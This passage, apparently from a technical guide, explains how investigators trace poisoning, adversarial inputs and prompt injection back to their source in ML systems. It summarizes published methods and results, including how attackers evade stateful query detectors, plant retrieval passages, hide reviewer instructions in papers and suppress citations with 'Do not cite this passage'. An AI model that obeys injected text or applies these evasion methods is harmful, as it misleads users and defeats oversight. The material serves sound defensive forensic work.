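Automatic drift alarms do little to show whether a change was deliberate. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a standard drift detector on models for networks of internet-connected devices. Only a few of its alarms coincided with poisoning, and the paper warns against treating an alarm as proof of an attack. A lack of alarms doesn't rule out poisoning either, because an attacker may target the drift detector too. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied drift detectors used alongside malware classifiers and found that attacks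 on the classifiers worked differently against the detectors. The investigator therefore needs to know how the drift detector was trained, including whether it was trained on the same suspect data.

It is better to compare the newer model with the approved one. If the patients have changed, retraining should help, and the newer model should do better than the approved one on recent patients. If it does worse, that is a reason to suspect its training data, although a model that learns from new cases can also lose some of its skill with rare ones without any poisoning.

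The investigator then looks at who supplied the data. Suppose the batches from weeks 36 to 41 contain 60 records that list surgery for patients who, according to their paper charts, needed only observation. One of the hospital's 12 clinics supplied 52 of them, although it supplies only 10% of all records. If the errors were spread evenly across all records, about 6 would have come from that clinic. The concentration points to a cause at the clinic, but that cause might be an honest mistake, such as a new clerk choosing the wrong menu entry. A careful attacker could spread the records over many accounts, so an even spread does not rule out poisoning.

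The direction of the change can help too. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the attacker's best strategy is to place every point just inside the limit, in the direction of the input they want accepted. Honest data scatter more widely. If one contributor's records repeatedly fell just inside the limit in force that day, and always on the same side, the pattern would be hard to explain by chance. But drift can also move in one direction, as it did when the X-ray software upgrade raised the breast-screening scores. The investigator should therefore ask whether the error would benefit anyone who could have influenced the data.

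Finally, the investigator can retrain the model without the suspect records. Starting from the last sound checkpoint, they add the later batches again under three conditions. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Data used after the last sound checkpoint | Wrong advice for the 40 patients |
|---|---|
| All records | 38 |
| All except the 60 suspect records | 4 |
| All except 60 randomly chosen records | 37 |

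The random removal is needed because retraining on less data could itself change the result. Chance differences between training runs could change it too, so the investigator should repeat each condition with several random seeds. The starting checkpoint must come from before the first poisoned batch. Otherwise some of the damage remains in the weights, and removing the later records may seem to have little effect. If the investigator can remove only whole batches, the result is less precise, because this also removes clean records. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, may narrow the group further.

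In this example, the 60 records caused most of the errors, but the experiment does not show why anyone submitted them. Removing genuine records of a new type of patient could also reverse a change in the model. The paper charts help to distinguish poisoning from ordinary drift, because drift produces accurate records and these were false. Checking the records for accuracy would fail for clean-label poisoning, where every label is correct, or for junk network traffic, which the network actually carried. The investigator would then need evidence about the sender, such as messages, account records or signs that a program generated the data.

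### Tay and ByteDance

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of data poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and said it would get smarter as people talked to it. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, the company publicly apologized and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not explain in detail.

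Tay is a poor example of slow poisoning because the episode took less than a day. It is also unclear how much users changed the model. Some of the offensive posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, which required no learning. Others were Tay's own replies, which could have come from altered weights, text stored during conversations, or the prompt alone. To find out, an investigator would need copies of the system from before and after the attack. If both copies gave the same offensive replies to the same prompts, with no stored conversations, the users had probably not changed the weights.

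In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of models in a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It denied that its commercial products or large language models were affected, and called reports of damage to more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars).

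Anonymous accounts online claimed that the intern had spent about two months altering shared code and planting malicious code in checkpoints to make colleagues' experiments fail. ByteDance's statement did not confirm these details. If they are accurate, the case resembles slow poisoning in that it went on for a long time and was hard to notice, but the intern targeted the training process rather than the data.

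An investigator who examined only the training batches would then find nothing wrong. A better test would be to repeat training from a sound checkpoint with exactly the same data, on a separate machine with trusted code. If the fault disappeared with the data unchanged, the investigator would turn to the code, the checkpoints and the people who could alter them.

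## Tracing a bad output to the training data that caused it

Knowing when the poisoning happened narrows the search to a few batches, but these may still contain thousands of records. In the hospital example, the paper charts revealed which 60 records were false. Without such outside evidence, the investigator has to start from the failure and work back to the training samples that caused it, a process called traceback.

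*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) defined the problem for neural networks. The investigator has the model, its whole training set, and an input x for which the model gave the wrong output y. The task is to find the training samples that caused this error. The search needs high precision (the share of flagged samples that are responsible), since any false alarm could lead to a false accusation. It also needs high recall (the share of responsible samples that are flagged), since several people may have supplied the poison together.

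### Why single samples look innocent

An investigator can test a sample by removing it and retraining the model, but a failure caused by poisoned data usually continues. If the investigator removes one of the hospital's 60 false records, the model still learns to recommend surgery from the other 59, so each false record looks as harmless as a genuine one. Testing every combination is impossible, because even 60 records have more than a billion billion subsets.

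Retraining the model once per sample, leaving that sample out each time, would take too long with a large dataset. Influence functions avoid this by estimating, from the finished model, how its loss on the bad output would change if a given sample were left out. Shan and colleagues tried them on an image classifier with a backdoor, and both precision and recall were below 69%. On a larger dataset of 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

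Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, blame a fixable bias instead. Common estimators give more weight to samples that the model still gets wrong. A model that has learned the poison well has a low loss on it, so the estimators overlook it. The proposed correction compares only the direction in which two examples push the weights:

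score = (g · g′) / (‖g‖ × ‖g′‖)

Here g is the gradient (the list of slopes ∂L/∂w) for a training sample, and g′ is the gradient for the bad output. The method adds up this score over several checkpoints. It often found every malicious sample without flagging a clean one. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score doesn't depend on how many copies of a sample the training set contains. All 60 false records could therefore score high, even though removing any one of them would change nothing.

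### Discarding innocent groups

Shan and colleagues search for groups. Their method repeatedly splits the training set in two and discards any part that the bad output does not depend on:

1. For each sample, calculate how the weights would shift if the model began to forget it. "Forgetting" means giving every class the same probability. The calculation uses only the model's last layer, and for large models a random 1% of that layer's weights.
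2. Sort the samples into two clusters with similar shifts.
3. Make a copy of the model and train it to forget one cluster while still answering the rest of the data correctly. This is much quicker than retraining from scratch.
4. Run the bad input on the copy. If the loss for the wrong answer y has not risen, the cluster is innocent, so discard it.
5. Split the remaining samples again, and repeat until no more can be discarded. The samples left over are the suspects.

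A low loss in step 4 means the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. In one test on small photographs, the original model had an average loss of 0.09, or a probability of about 91%. After the copy forgot an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, or about 98%, because poison now made up more of what the copy had learned. After it forgot the poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, or about 0.1%. This large difference makes it easy to identify which cluster to discard.

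Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on image and malware classifiers, in nine combinations of attack and dataset with 1,000 bad outputs each. Average precision was at least 98.4% and average recall at least 96.8% in every combination. The hardest cases were clean-label attacks, where the poisoned samples lie closer to the unpoisoned ones. Tracing one of these attacks took 10.7 rounds of splitting on average, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary backdoor on the same dataset. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU.

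Most of the poisoned samples that the method missed were ineffective. In one backdoor test, removing them and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned samples lowered it by 1.02%. Missing ineffective samples matters little for repairing the model, but someone who supplied only such samples might escape notice.

The investigator could instead reconstruct the trigger with Neural Cleanse and search the training data for it. Shan and colleagues found that this worked almost as well when the trigger was a simple coloured square, with 98.7% precision and 96.6% recall. When the trigger was a real pair of glasses, Neural Cleanse found no trigger and the search failed completely.

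These results depend on white-box access, including the complete training data, and on having the exact bad input. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker poisoned at most half the data and did not tamper with the training process, so the method would not suit a case like the one alleged at ByteDance.

### Testing whether poisoning was the cause

The first round of splitting tests whether the bad output came from poisoning at all. If it did, the model should still produce that output after forgetting the innocent cluster. A failure caused by an adversarial input or an ordinary mistake depends on finer details of the model, so forgetting either cluster should disrupt it. If the method cannot discard either cluster, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning was not the cause and stop.

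They tried this on 100 adversarial inputs for each combination of four attacks and five datasets, and on 100 ordinary mistakes per dataset. The test did not misclassify any of these 2,500 failures as poisoning. But if an attacker spreads the poison over both clusters, neither can be discarded, and a real poisoning looks like an ordinary mistake.

The replay test cannot always distinguish an adversarial input from a backdoor that was in the model from the start, but the clustering test could if the backdoor came from poisoned data.

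### Attempts to hide the poison

Shan and colleagues also played the attacker, with full knowledge of the method and the training data. They tried six ways of evading it:

- making the poisoned samples resemble honest ones
- using a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image
- adding harmless samples to fill the gap between the two groups
- splitting the poison into two dissimilar groups
- combining two triggers in one input
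- poisoning up to half of the data

Attempts to disguise the poison usually weakened the attack before they did much to hinder tracing. In a face recognition model, making the poison resemble honest data cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, but tracing still had 95.9% precision and 96.7% recall. Adding 10,000 harmless samples cut the success rate to 21% and tracing precision to 94.1%. When the attacker poisoned half of the data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

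Rose and colleagues found that training a model to forget samples differs significantly from never training on them, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. They also report new attacks that evade tracing methods based on forgetting. An investigator who relies on step 3 should therefore confirm the result by retraining the model without the suspected samples.

### When many parties train one model

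In federated learning, the model's owner never sees the training data. Each party, such as a hospital or a phone, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. A server combines the changes and sends out the new model for another round. The investigator cannot search the training samples but can try to find out which party sent harmful changes.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, do this with a method called FLForensics. By default, the server saves the shared model and every party's change once every ten rounds. After a bad output, the investigator calculates how much each party's changes pushed the model towards it:

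s = −Σ α × (∇L · u)

Here u is the party's change in one saved round, ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the bad output, and α is the server's step size. A positive s means the party's changes made the wrong answer more likely.

Investigators who relied on this score alone would accuse some honest parties. Suppose several hospitals train the surgery classifier together and one of them is a trauma centre. Most of its patients really need surgery, so its changes make "surgery" more likely for everyone, including the patient who received bad advice. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, for an unrelated input with the same label. This input can be random noise. The trauma centre's changes raise both scores, while an attacker's changes mainly raise the first.

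The method groups parties with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It then flags as attackers each group whose ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. Suppose the method keeps 20 attackers, each with s = 10 and s′ = 1, and 10 honest parties, each with s = 8 and s′ = 9. The combined ratio is (20 × 1 + 10 × 9) / (20 × 10 + 10 × 8) = 0.39. The attackers' ratio is 0.1 and the honest parties' ratio is 1.1, so the method flags only the attackers.

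The combined ratio is a kind of average, so at least one group always falls at or below it. Even if everyone were honest and the bad output were an ordinary mistake, the method would produce a false accusation whenever it kept a group. The investigator must therefore first establish that poisoning caused the failure. Jia and colleagues suggest treating the failure as an ordinary mistake if every kept group has a ratio between 0.2 and 5. This rule correctly classified 48 of 50 poisoned failures and 49 of 50 others.

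In the main experiments, 20% of the parties were malicious. FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of parties correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones, or 3 out of 80. Jia and colleagues adapted Shan's method for comparison and even gave it the parties' private data, but it wrongly flagged up to 37.5% of honest parties. The saved records took up between 3 and 22 gigabytes. FLForensics missed 35% of attackers who misbehaved in only a random fifth of the rounds, though their attack worked only 20% of the time.

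The comparison also exposed a weakness of Shan's method in ordinary training. When some classes had far more examples than others and the attacker targeted a large class, the method wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean samples. About 10% of the data were poisoned, so poisoned samples made up only about 37% of those flagged. FLForensics, adapted to score samples instead of parties, wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean samples.

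Attackers can also divide the poisoned samples among several parties. Removing one party's data at a time then fails for the same reason as removing single samples. Rose and colleagues instead score each sample by the direction of its gradient and rank each party by the average of its few highest scores, so a party with a thousand honest samples and five poisoned ones can still rank near the top.

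### Tracing the outputs of a language model

A language model has billions of weights, so storing a gradient for every training sample takes a lot of space, and each sample's effect is spread thinly over all those weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares samples through the model's activations. Its method, RepT, joins two lists of numbers into a signature for each sample. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which reflect how the model represents the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which gives the direction the activations would have to move to produce that answer. RepT makes the same kind of signature for the bad output and ranks the training samples by how closely their signatures match it.

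Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,000 samples, of which 250 contained a backdoor. For each model, an average of at least 99.7% of the 250 samples that RepT ranked highest contained the backdoor. The best older method reached no more than about 8%, barely above the 5% expected from picking samples at random. In another test, 100 of 1,000 samples contained a false fact, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, and between 88% and 98% of RepT's top 100 samples were among them. RepT can also highlight the words in a training sample that contributed most, so an investigator can see whether the match concerns the false fact or something incidental.

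An investigator would not know where in the ranking to stop. Li and colleagues checked the top 250 samples knowing there were 250 poisoned ones. If the investigator flagged the top 500, at least half would be clean. RepT would also produce a ranking for an unpoisoned model. A high rank shows only a resemblance, so the investigator still has to retrain the model without the flagged samples to test whether they caused the output.

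### Tracing insecure code without the model

Code completion models suggest the next lines of a program. An attacker can publish code that trains such a model to suggest insecure lines whenever a certain comment appears. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) presents CodeTracer, which traces these suggestions to the training data that caused them. It uses only the fine-tuning files and one reported prompt and completion, without the model's gradients or weights.

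CodeTracer works in three stages:

1. A separate language model reads the bad completion and writes a "fingerprint" of it. This describes the insecure behaviour in plain language, gives a standard form of the code and lists ways to disguise it.
2. A search program splits every training file into functions and compares each one with the insecure code. It keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
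3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether they show the same unsafe behaviour.

The tests covered eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw. The training set contained 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, though one attack used 140. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success rates to 3% or less. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer missed only 5% of the poisoned files when an attacker padded the insecure functions with irrelevant code, and 2% when an attacker added comments telling the language model to ignore those functions.

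Shan's method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files in the same tests. Gao and colleagues explain that insecure code written to look ordinary does not form a separate cluster. The poison was also much rarer, usually making up 0.025% of the files, compared with 10% of the data in Shan's own backdoor tests.

CodeTracer looks for similar behaviour but does not test what caused the output. It could therefore also flag a file in which an honest programmer wrote the same insecure lines by mistake.

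### Why most flagged files can be innocent

CodeTracer's main table of false alarms lists 40 for the simplest attack and the first security flaw. That is 40 out of 80,000, or 0.05%, which rounds to a false-alarm rate of 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files, and CodeTracer found almost all of them, so two thirds of the about 60 files it flagged were not poisoned.

The accuracy figures in the appendix confirm the count, with 79,980 of 80,020 decisions correct. The other tests with 20 poisoned files each produced between 25 and 72 false alarms, so between 56% and 78% of the flagged files were clean. The two sets of figures disagree for a few attacks, usually because the accuracy count seems to leave out the poisoned files.

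Shan's test of an ordinary backdoor on small photographs had nearly the same false-alarm rate but far more poison:

| | Shan and colleagues, photographs | CodeTracer, code files |
|---|---|---|
| Clean samples | 45,000 | 80,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 5,000 | 20 |
| Clean samples flagged | About 25 (0.06%) | 40 (0.05%) |
| Poisoned samples flagged | About 4,945 | About 20 |
| Share of flagged samples that are innocent | 0.5% | 67% |

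An investigator should therefore ask for the number of false alarms, not just the rate. CodeTracer examines only 500 files closely in each trace, so 40 false alarms are about 8% of the clean files it judged. That percentage is a more realistic measure of how often the last stage makes a mistake.

CodeTracer is still useful, because reading 60 files is much easier than reading 80,020, but it would be a mistake to assume that all 60 caused the insecure suggestions. Retraining without any of the 60 would probably stop the suggestions, but it would not show which files were responsible. To find out, the investigator could train one model without the files that look deliberately disguised and another without the rest of the flagged files. If only the first model stops making the suggestions, the other flagged files probably didn't cause them.

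### Searching for 250 documents

Poisoned documents can make up a far smaller share of the training data than this. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on ordinary text plus documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size respond to the trigger with gibberish, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

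Suppose one in a million of a training set's 250 million documents is poisoned. A method that examined every document and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the clean ones would flag 125,000 clean documents, and only 0.2% of all the documents it flagged would be poisoned. The investigator therefore needs a first stage that discards nearly everything, as CodeTracer's search does, and the poisoned documents have to rank near the very top to be kept. With 8 million clean files, CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% of the poisoned ones. However, the poisoned files contained a recognizable security flaw to search for, and documents that plant a backdoor to subtly change a chatbot's opinions might not contain anything as recognizable.

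Because the attacker needs many documents that teach the model the same response, finding one may lead the investigator to the others, especially if they share an exact trigger that an ordinary text search can find.

Poisoned documents can remain in the training data even after the backdoor stops working. In the same experiment, 100 documents did not reliably plant the backdoor. An investigator who removed 150 of the 250 poisoned documents and retrained might therefore see the gibberish disappear while the other 100, perhaps from a second contributor, remained in the data.

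The experiment tested a simple backdoor in models much smaller than the largest commercial ones. It does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more complicated behaviour.

### From a sample to its contributor

Traceback produces a list of samples. To find out who supplied them, the investigator needs records of their provenance, meaning where each sample came from and what happened to it afterwards. For the hospital's classifier, a useful record would contain the clinic and account that sent each patient's data, the date, a hash of the data on arrival, and every later change to the data or its label. Shan and colleagues consider it impossible to assign blame without effective provenance tracking, and say that how to keep such records accurate and safe from tampering is an open problem.

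A supplier's name beside a poisoned sample does not prove that the supplier poisoned it. Training data may pass through collectors, labellers and brokers, and an intruder can alter them on the owner's server after all the checks. Comparing the sample used in training with the supplier's original copy can reveal such changes. If the two match, the sample was already poisoned when it was submitted, but the supplier may have collected it from a public website in good faith, or someone could have stolen the supplier's account. Jia and colleagues note that in federated learning, a malicious party may be a genuine participant whose device an attacker has taken over.

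When several contributors appear on the list, the investigator can test each one by retraining the model without that contributor's flagged samples. If the failure continues, the contributor may still have supplied poison, since the others' poison may be enough to cause the failure on its own. The investigator can also train a model on trusted data plus only that contributor's flagged samples. If this model fails in the same way, those samples were enough to cause the failure.

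An attacker may also try to frame an innocent supplier. Someone could copy insecure code from a rival's public files and falsely report that the model suggested it. CodeTracer assumes that reports are honest and never queries the model, so it might well flag the rival's files. To guard against this, the investigator can replay the reported prompt on the preserved model. If many attempts fail to produce the reported code, the investigator has no good reason to begin a traceback.

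In a more sophisticated fraud, the attacker builds an input that really makes the model fail and also leads the traceback to an innocent supplier's data. Replay would not expose this. Shan and colleagues expect it to be harder than an ordinary attack, since the attacker would need access to the training data, but they did not test it. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action against a supplier. That person should look for evidence outside the model, such as the supplier's original files and login records, because a second traceback from the same input could repeat the mistake.

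## Examining the inputs the model received

Because an adversarial input doesn't change the weights or the training data, the exact input the model received may be the only evidence of the attack. Edwards and colleagues list the samples a model has examined among the artifacts an investigator should look for, but a service that logs only its predictions will not have kept them.

### How small changes add up

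Suppose a simple classifier decides whether a small grey picture shows a stop sign. The picture has 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness x between 0 and 1, and the classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

A positive score means "stop sign". Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.1. One stop sign scores +1.5.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is about five steps, which a person would hardly notice. But every change pushes the score in the same direction, so together they lower it by

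1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2.0

The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer sees a stop sign.

Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1, randomly moving 1,000 input values up or down by 0.02 typically changes the score by 0.02 × 0.1 × √1,000 = 0.06. A slightly noisy camera is therefore a poor explanation for a tiny change that reverses a confident answer.

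Neural networks often behave roughly linearly over small input changes, so the attacker uses the slope of the loss for each pixel in place of a linear model's weights. Without access to the model, an attacker can estimate these slopes by sending many slightly different pictures and observing the outputs. Alternatively, the attacker can build the adversarial input on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. Estimating the slopes leaves a long series of queries in the target's log, while using a substitute may leave only one.

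### Examining a suspicious input

The investigator works through five steps:

1. Recover the input as it was before any resizing or compression, along with the exact numbers that entered the model. Hash both.
2. Replay the input on the preserved model, with the preprocessing that was in use at the time.
3. Measure how small a change restores the right answer.
4. Compare the input with the original scene or document.
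5. Search the logs for similar queries, from all accounts.

The first step matters because a thumbnail averages neighbouring pixels. If the attacker brightened one pixel by 0.02 and darkened the next by 0.02, their average does not change. If the model answers correctly when a compressed copy is replayed, that does not prove the original was harmless.

For the third step, the investigator can gradually mix the original picture back into the altered one. In the example, undoing a quarter of the alteration brings the score back to zero, since −0.5 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 0. Attackers usually keep their changes small, so many adversarial inputs lie just past the point where the model's answer changes. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that uses this tendency to look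 for accounts that send many inputs whose two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities. Innocent borderline inputs look the same, so the investigator should also measure some of the model's ordinary mistakes for comparison.

The fourth step can expose an alteration made between the camera and the model, but not one made to the object itself. If someone put stickers on a real stop sign, the logged picture and the scene will match, so the investigator needs the sign or photographs of it from before the incident.

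### Searching the logs for an attack being tuned

Attackers who tune an input by trial and error usually send thousands of nearly identical queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for such queries. The detector rounds each picture's pixel values, so that small changes often disappear, then hashes many short segments and keeps some of the hashes as a fingerprint. Nearly identical pictures share most of their hashes, so if a new picture shares too many with any earlier one, Blacklight treats it as part of an attack, whichever account sent it.

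Blacklight detected four of the five attacks tested after two to six queries, and the fifth after fewer than 40 on average. It also flagged more than 90% of the queries in each of those four attacks, which helps an investigator recover the whole series. Some attacks begin with the original picture and end with the finished adversarial input, so the log may contain both pictures needed for the comparison in step four.

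Blacklight's own records are less useful as evidence because its designers expect the owner to clear the stored fingerprints every day or two, and nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a picture. An owner who wants to examine the queries later has to save them separately.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to evade this kind of detector. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how similar two pictures can be before the detector rejects one, then keeps later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Against Blacklight and three similar detectors, the success rate of the best attacks rose from near 0% to almost 100%. Because the attacker learns from rejections, the log may contain those early rejections. Searching saved logs after the incident might be harder to evade,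 since it gives the attacker no feedback.

*Query Provenance Analysis*, a 2024 paper on the same problem, criticizes detectors that compare queries one pair at a time, because honest queries can also resemble each other. A security camera, for example, may send hundreds of almost identical frames. Lee and colleagues try to distinguish attacks from honest queries by looking at the model's probabilities over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to the previous answer, so the probabilities depend on one another in a way that those for camera frames should not. On sequences that mixed honest and malicious queries, their method detected up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. The corresponding figures for the best comparable detector were 97% and 42%.

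The method works only if the owner logged the probabilities as well as the final labels.

If the search finds no series, the attacker may have tuned the input on a substitute model or on a downloaded copy of the target.

### An evasion of a commercial image classifier

Kuppa, Grzonkowski and Lekhac (2018), in *Enabling Trust in Deep Learning Models*, tried to get 400 pictures of assault rifles past Image Analyzer without access to its weights. Forensic and security companies use this commercial service to flag pictures of weapons, drugs, violence and similar content. It returns a probability for each category and by default flags a picture at 50% or more.

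Kuppa and colleagues first built adversarial pictures on seven substitute models with four published methods. At most 17% of the pictures from any combination of model and method escaped detection. Some combinations produced only a system error, code −25. Random noise did not cause this error, so they suspected that the service had recognized the attack without recovering the true content of the picture.

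Their own method changed only pixels that mattered to several substitute models at once. Depending on the substitute, 84% to 97% of the pictures escaped. They also compared it with two methods that rely on repeated queries:

| Method | Pictures that escaped | Queries | Pictures that caused error −25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries, finite differences | 18% | More than 10,000 | 72% |
| Repeated queries, estimated slopes | 55% | 7,600 | 45% |
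| Kuppa and colleagues' method | 97% | 856 | 3% |

The provider could easily have found traces of the clumsier attacks, which caused hundreds of errors and approached or exceeded the test account's limit of 10,000 queries. The best attack left about 12 errors among 400 pictures. An investigator without the pictures could easily have mistaken those errors for a server fault.

This was a researchers' test, but a real case would present the same difficulty. When a picture gets past such a filter, nothing visibly fails, so nobody may think to preserve the evidence. The provider also updated its models often, so by the time someone noticed, replaying the picture on the current version might have given the right answer.

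### Inferring the attacker's method from one input

An investigator who has both the altered picture and the original can subtract one from the other to isolate the alteration. In the linear example, the alteration raises or lowers each pixel depending on the sign of that pixel's weight. If the attacker used the suspected model, the alteration should match the signs of that model's weights at all 1,000 pixels. An unrelated model would match at about 500, give or take 16. A match at 900 would be strong evidence that the attacker had the suspected model or a closely related one.

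If the model is a neural network, the investigator can run several known attack methods on several candidate models, starting from the original picture, and see which combination best reproduces the alteration. The best match is only a lead until tests on altered pictures of known origin show how often this procedure gives the wrong method or model.

The procedure can fail if compression erases the alteration or if different methods produce similar ones. Models trained on similar data may also share many of the features that an attacker exploits. An attacker who combines several substitute models, as Kuppa and colleagues did, produces an alteration that isn't specific to any one of them. If the source model is public, identifying it hardly narrows the list of suspects.

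### Injected text and poisoned document stores

With language models, the attacker can write the harmful part of the input in plain words. Injected text is often an instruction, such as one to ignore the user and recommend a certain product. It can also be a false statement that the model repeats because the application presents it as reference material.

Many applications look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The application splits its documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It also turns the user's question into a list of numbers, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the model's input. To poison the documents, an attacker needs a passage that the search will retrieve and that will steer the model's answer. A simple way to get the passage retrieved is to begin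 it with the question the attacker expects users to ask.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages each. Three planted passages per question made a language model give the attacker's wrong answer to 39% to 68% of the target questions, compared with 5% to 17% without them.

Models differ greatly in how easily such passages mislead them. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tested six models against five kinds of poisoning. On one set of questions, Google's Gemma repeated a planted answer in 86% to 95% of cases. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did so in only 3% to 6%, mainly because it declined to answer nearly all the questions.

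Injected text may be invisible to people reading the same document. The newspaper Nikkei found that papers by researchers from 14 universities contained instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, hidden in white or tiny letters. A printed copy would not reveal these instructions, so an investigator needs the original file and the text the software extracted from it.

### Tracing an answer to a passage

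A model's input may contain hundreds of passages. Context traceback is the search for the ones that caused a bad answer. It resembles the search for poisoned training data but is much quicker, because the investigator can remove a passage and run the model again without retraining it.

The investigator can remove one passage at a time and see how much less probable the bad answer becomes. As with poisoned training samples, this fails if the attacker planted several copies. Giving the model each passage alone works well for copies, but not for text that the attacker has split into parts. For instance, neither passage has an effect alone if one says that Bob's favourite phrase is "No idea" and the other tells the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase.

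It is also risky to ask a language model which passages support the answer. When attackers added "Do not cite this passage" to their planted text, the precision of GPT-4o's citations fell from 77–88% to 37–55%.

TracLLM divides the input passages into groups and adds the groups to the model's input in various orders, measuring how much each group raises the probability of the bad answer. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until only five passages are left. Because it tests groups in combination, it can find instructions that work only together.

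*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention instead. For each passage, it measures the attention from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens and averages the five highest values. It ignores the rest because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. Attention can also spread across several planted passages, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

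The two papers tested the methods on the same data. In the first test, the researchers inserted an instruction five times into documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words. In the second, they put five false passages per question into a document store, and the application retrieved 50 passages. Every method had to name five passages:

| Method | Precision, injected instructions | Recall, injected instructions | Time | Precision, poisoned store | Time |
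|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 s | 24–34% | 19–33 s |
| Test each passage alone | 94–98% | 77–83% | 4–5 s | 75–87% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 s | 78–89% | 96–144 s |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 s | 89–96% | 6–9 s |

Recall for injected instructions could not reach 100% because some instructions spanned two passages, which left more than five passages to find. For the poisoned stores, recall was about the same as precision.

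Testing each passage alone takes little compute, but it often misses instructions that an attacker has split across passages. In a test with two passages that worked only together, this method found 14% of the injected instructions and 36% of the false passages. TracLLM found more than 90% of both, and AttnTrace found at least 98%.

TracLLM's results can also mislead because it always flags five passages, even if none of them is responsible. When the attacker planted only one text, TracLLM's recall was above 90%, but its precision was 24% for instructions and 18% for false passages, so most of the flagged passages were not the attacker's.

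The investigator should therefore remove the suspect passages and ask the question again. Removing the five passages that TracLLM flagged cut the success rate of injected instructions from between 77% and 96% to 3% or less. The investigator can also ask the question with no passages. If the model still gives the bad answer, the cause may lie in its weights or its standing instructions.

AttnTrace requires access to the model's attention, which providers of closed models do not reveal. For these models, AttnTrace used the attention of an open model, Llama 3.1-8B, instead, and worked about as well. With three injected instructions, it found 92% of the passages that had misled GPT-5, and removing the passages it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. The drop in the success rate is the more important result, because Llama's attention can show only what influences Llama, whereas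 removing the passages tests their effect on GPT-5.

The researchers also tried AttnTrace on a real paper containing a hidden instruction, after GPT-4o-mini had recommended accepting the paper. AttnTrace searched 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction first. This is a single case, and the instruction was blatant.

### Attackers who expect a traceback

The TracLLM paper reports good results against 13 known attacks, none of them designed to evade TracLLM. It also offers a proof that TracLLM will find the responsible passages, but only in two simplified cases that real models don't fit neatly. In the first, the bad answer appears exactly when all the planted passages are present. In the second, it appears exactly when at least one of them is present. The proof also requires at least as many suspects as planted passages.

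Wang and colleagues designed an attack against AttnTrace by optimizing a string of characters to make the model give the attacker's answer while paying little attention to the planted text. The model still gave the attacker's answer 94% to 98% of the time, but AttnTrace ranked the planted text first in every one of those cases. The attacker apparently could not steer the answer with text that the model barely attended to. The test used only one planted text, placed at the end of the input, so other arrangements might still evade AttnTrace.

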